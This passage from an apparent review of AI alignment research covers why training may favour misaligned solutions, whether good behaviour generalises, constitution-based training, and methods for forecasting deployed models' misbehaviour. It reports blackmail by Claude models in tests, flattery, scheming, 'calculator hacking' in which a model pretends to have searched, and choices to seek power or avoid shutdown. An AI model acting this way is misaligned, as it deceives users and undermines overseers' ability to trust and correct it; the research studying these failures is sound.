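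ln( p(U) / p(V) ) = (λ_V − λ_U) ln n − (ℓ_U − ℓ_V) n.

Here ℓ_U and ℓ_V are the losses of the two solutions. The local learning coefficient λ measures a solution's complexity and is lower when more of the surrounding weights fit almost equally well. The first term favours the simple solution but grows only with the logarithm of n. The second favours the accurate solution and grows in proportion to n, so it eventually outweighs the first.

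Suppose the complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 and a λ that is higher by 5. With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 46 − 10 = 36, so the simple solution is more than 10¹⁵ times as probable. The two are equally probable at about 54,500 examples. With 100,000, the right-hand side is 58 − 100 = −42, so the complex solution is far more probable. If the two losses are equal, as in ordinary underspecification, the simple solution's advantage keeps growing as the developer adds data.

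Validation would measure the simple solution's loss accurately, but a developer who has never seen the better solution wouldn't know that a lower loss was possible. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot could make the problem worse, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

The formula behind this calculation drops smaller terms, which may matter when n is modest. More importantly, the calculation assumes Bayesian inference, which is not how developers train language models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that later steps of ordinary training resemble Bayesian inference with more data. They cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and then settled on a more complex one, as the theory would predict. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the more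 complex one memorised the training tasks.

The argument also assumes that aligned behaviour is the more complex option. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find this plausible because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rule of thumb could satisfy most training examples. Nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same large assistant, so their calculation shows how training could favour the wrong solution but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

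They use it to argue that developers need a theory linking data to a network's internal structure and behaviour. They consider the objections that trial and error has worked so far and that such a theory may be out of reach. They reply that early steam engines also came from trial and error, but engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures and temperatures.

### Does good behaviour generalise as well as ability?

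Researchers disagree about whether "inductive bias" is a useful term for traits such as honesty. It usually refers to low-level preferences, such as an optimiser's tendency towards small weights. Nobody has shown how such preferences combine to produce honesty or scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers would reject. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "generalisation propensities" and study these directly, by training a model on a narrow signal and measuring a broad trait. Others treat low-level preferences and traits such as honesty as one subject, and expect any account of honesty to build on theories of simpler cases. Mitchell's definition is broad enough to cover a tendency towards honesty, but it doesn't explain that tendency.

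A more important disagreement is whether good behaviour carries over to new situations as well as ability does. Pessimists argue that almost any training task, even a badly designed one, rewards general ability, whereas only carefully chosen feedback rewards human values. Mistakes in ability also tend to be easier to notice. If a model has learned a wrong formula, its program may crash, which prompts the model to look for the error. A model that has learned to flatter users instead of helping them gets no such signal, so it has no reason to change unless it already favours helping over flattering.

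Optimists reply that an agent can apply a goal to a new situation as soon as it understands the situation, as people sometimes do. They also argue that a model could learn to want what its developers want, which would give it a reason to correct its own values. Pessimists answer that training would first have to instil that wish accurately. Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides. It shows that a little training can change behaviour on unrelated requests, and good training might spread in the same way. But the harm was greatest on requests similar to the training data, and if good behaviour follows the same pattern, it will be weakest in unfamiliar situations.

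### Broader training and written specifications

Training a model on situations like those in a test can improve its test score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* gives an example from a test of whether Claude models resort to blackmail. Training on prompts very similar to those in the test significantly reduced the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment. The blackmail test had become less useful for detecting misalignment, much as a test set loses its value when a developer uses it to choose between methods.

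Other training had broader effects. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The January 2026 version of the constitution, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution*, sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. According to *Teaching Claude Why*, the documents and stories together reduced misaligned behaviour in such tests by more than a factor of three, although they were unrelated to the test scenario. Training on a wide range of safety-relevant situations also helped. Teaching the model to explain the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training on examples alone, which was often not enough.

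In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly that a written specification can determine behaviour that examples leave unspecified. Between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches the intended behaviour, they trained models on artificial documents that discuss a specification of that behaviour. Two models could then receive identical fine-tuning and still end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour when models acted as agents, carrying out tasks on their own.

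The documents act like the starting weights in the linear example, except that a developer can choose their content for a reason and has to get it right. Because the same fine-tuning examples fit different specifications, testing a model on more such examples won't reveal a mistake in the specification.

### Predicting misbehaviour from real conversations

Developers usually test safety with invented scenarios or with requests that have caused trouble before. Such tests can show what a model does under pressure, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. The results are also weaker evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it may behave differently in each.

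In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these responses as their forecast. After release, they measured the rate in real conversations with the new model in the same way. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

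The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues finalised these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at its results in deployment.

| Type of content | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
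| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Over three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates, and forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation must come from the large differences between categories, since some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. Comparing the forecasts with the assumption that each rate stays the same is therefore a harder test.

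By that standard, the method did not clearly succeed. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Looking only at those categories favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor in each of them. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much.

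The method predicted whether a rate would rise or fall more accurately than a test built from requests that had previously caused misbehaviour. For prohibited content, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test in 16. Among the 13 larger changes, the method was right 12 times and the test seven times.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new responses to conversations from its own deployment. This removed any difference between old and new conversations, but large errors remained, mostly because the simulation differed from the real system in ways such as how tools behaved. Without those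 differences, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

That is encouraging for releases whose users behave much like those of the previous model, but it doesn't show that the forecasts would hold if a new ability changed what people ask for. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The study also used the same automated graders before and after release, so the two rates could agree even if the graders missed some cases.

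Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use outside services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool use and access to read-only services. They then had a third model judge whether work was real or simulated. It mistook simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

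### Forecasting rare behaviours

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates such risks from requests that haven't yet caused a failure. A model's answers to the same request vary, so each request has some probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers or, for a specific harmful answer, by calculating its probability directly.

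These small probabilities add up. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. Often, though, a few requests carry most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. They convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). If S is the share of requests with a score above ψ, then for the riskiest requests

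ln S = aψ + b

approximately, where a and b are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have a probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). On this line, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third each time the share falls tenfold, here from 6 to 4.

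| Share of requests at least this risky | Probability of harm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

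Another, more realistic measure was the chance that a sampled answer contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. In a separate test, a model with various standing instructions chose between safe actions and actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not.

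Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, so their results apply to changes in scale, not distribution shift. Attackers may change their requests after seeing what fails, and a more capable model may attract requests that earlier users never made. If those requests cause a different kind of failure, extrapolating from old requests won't predict how often it occurs.
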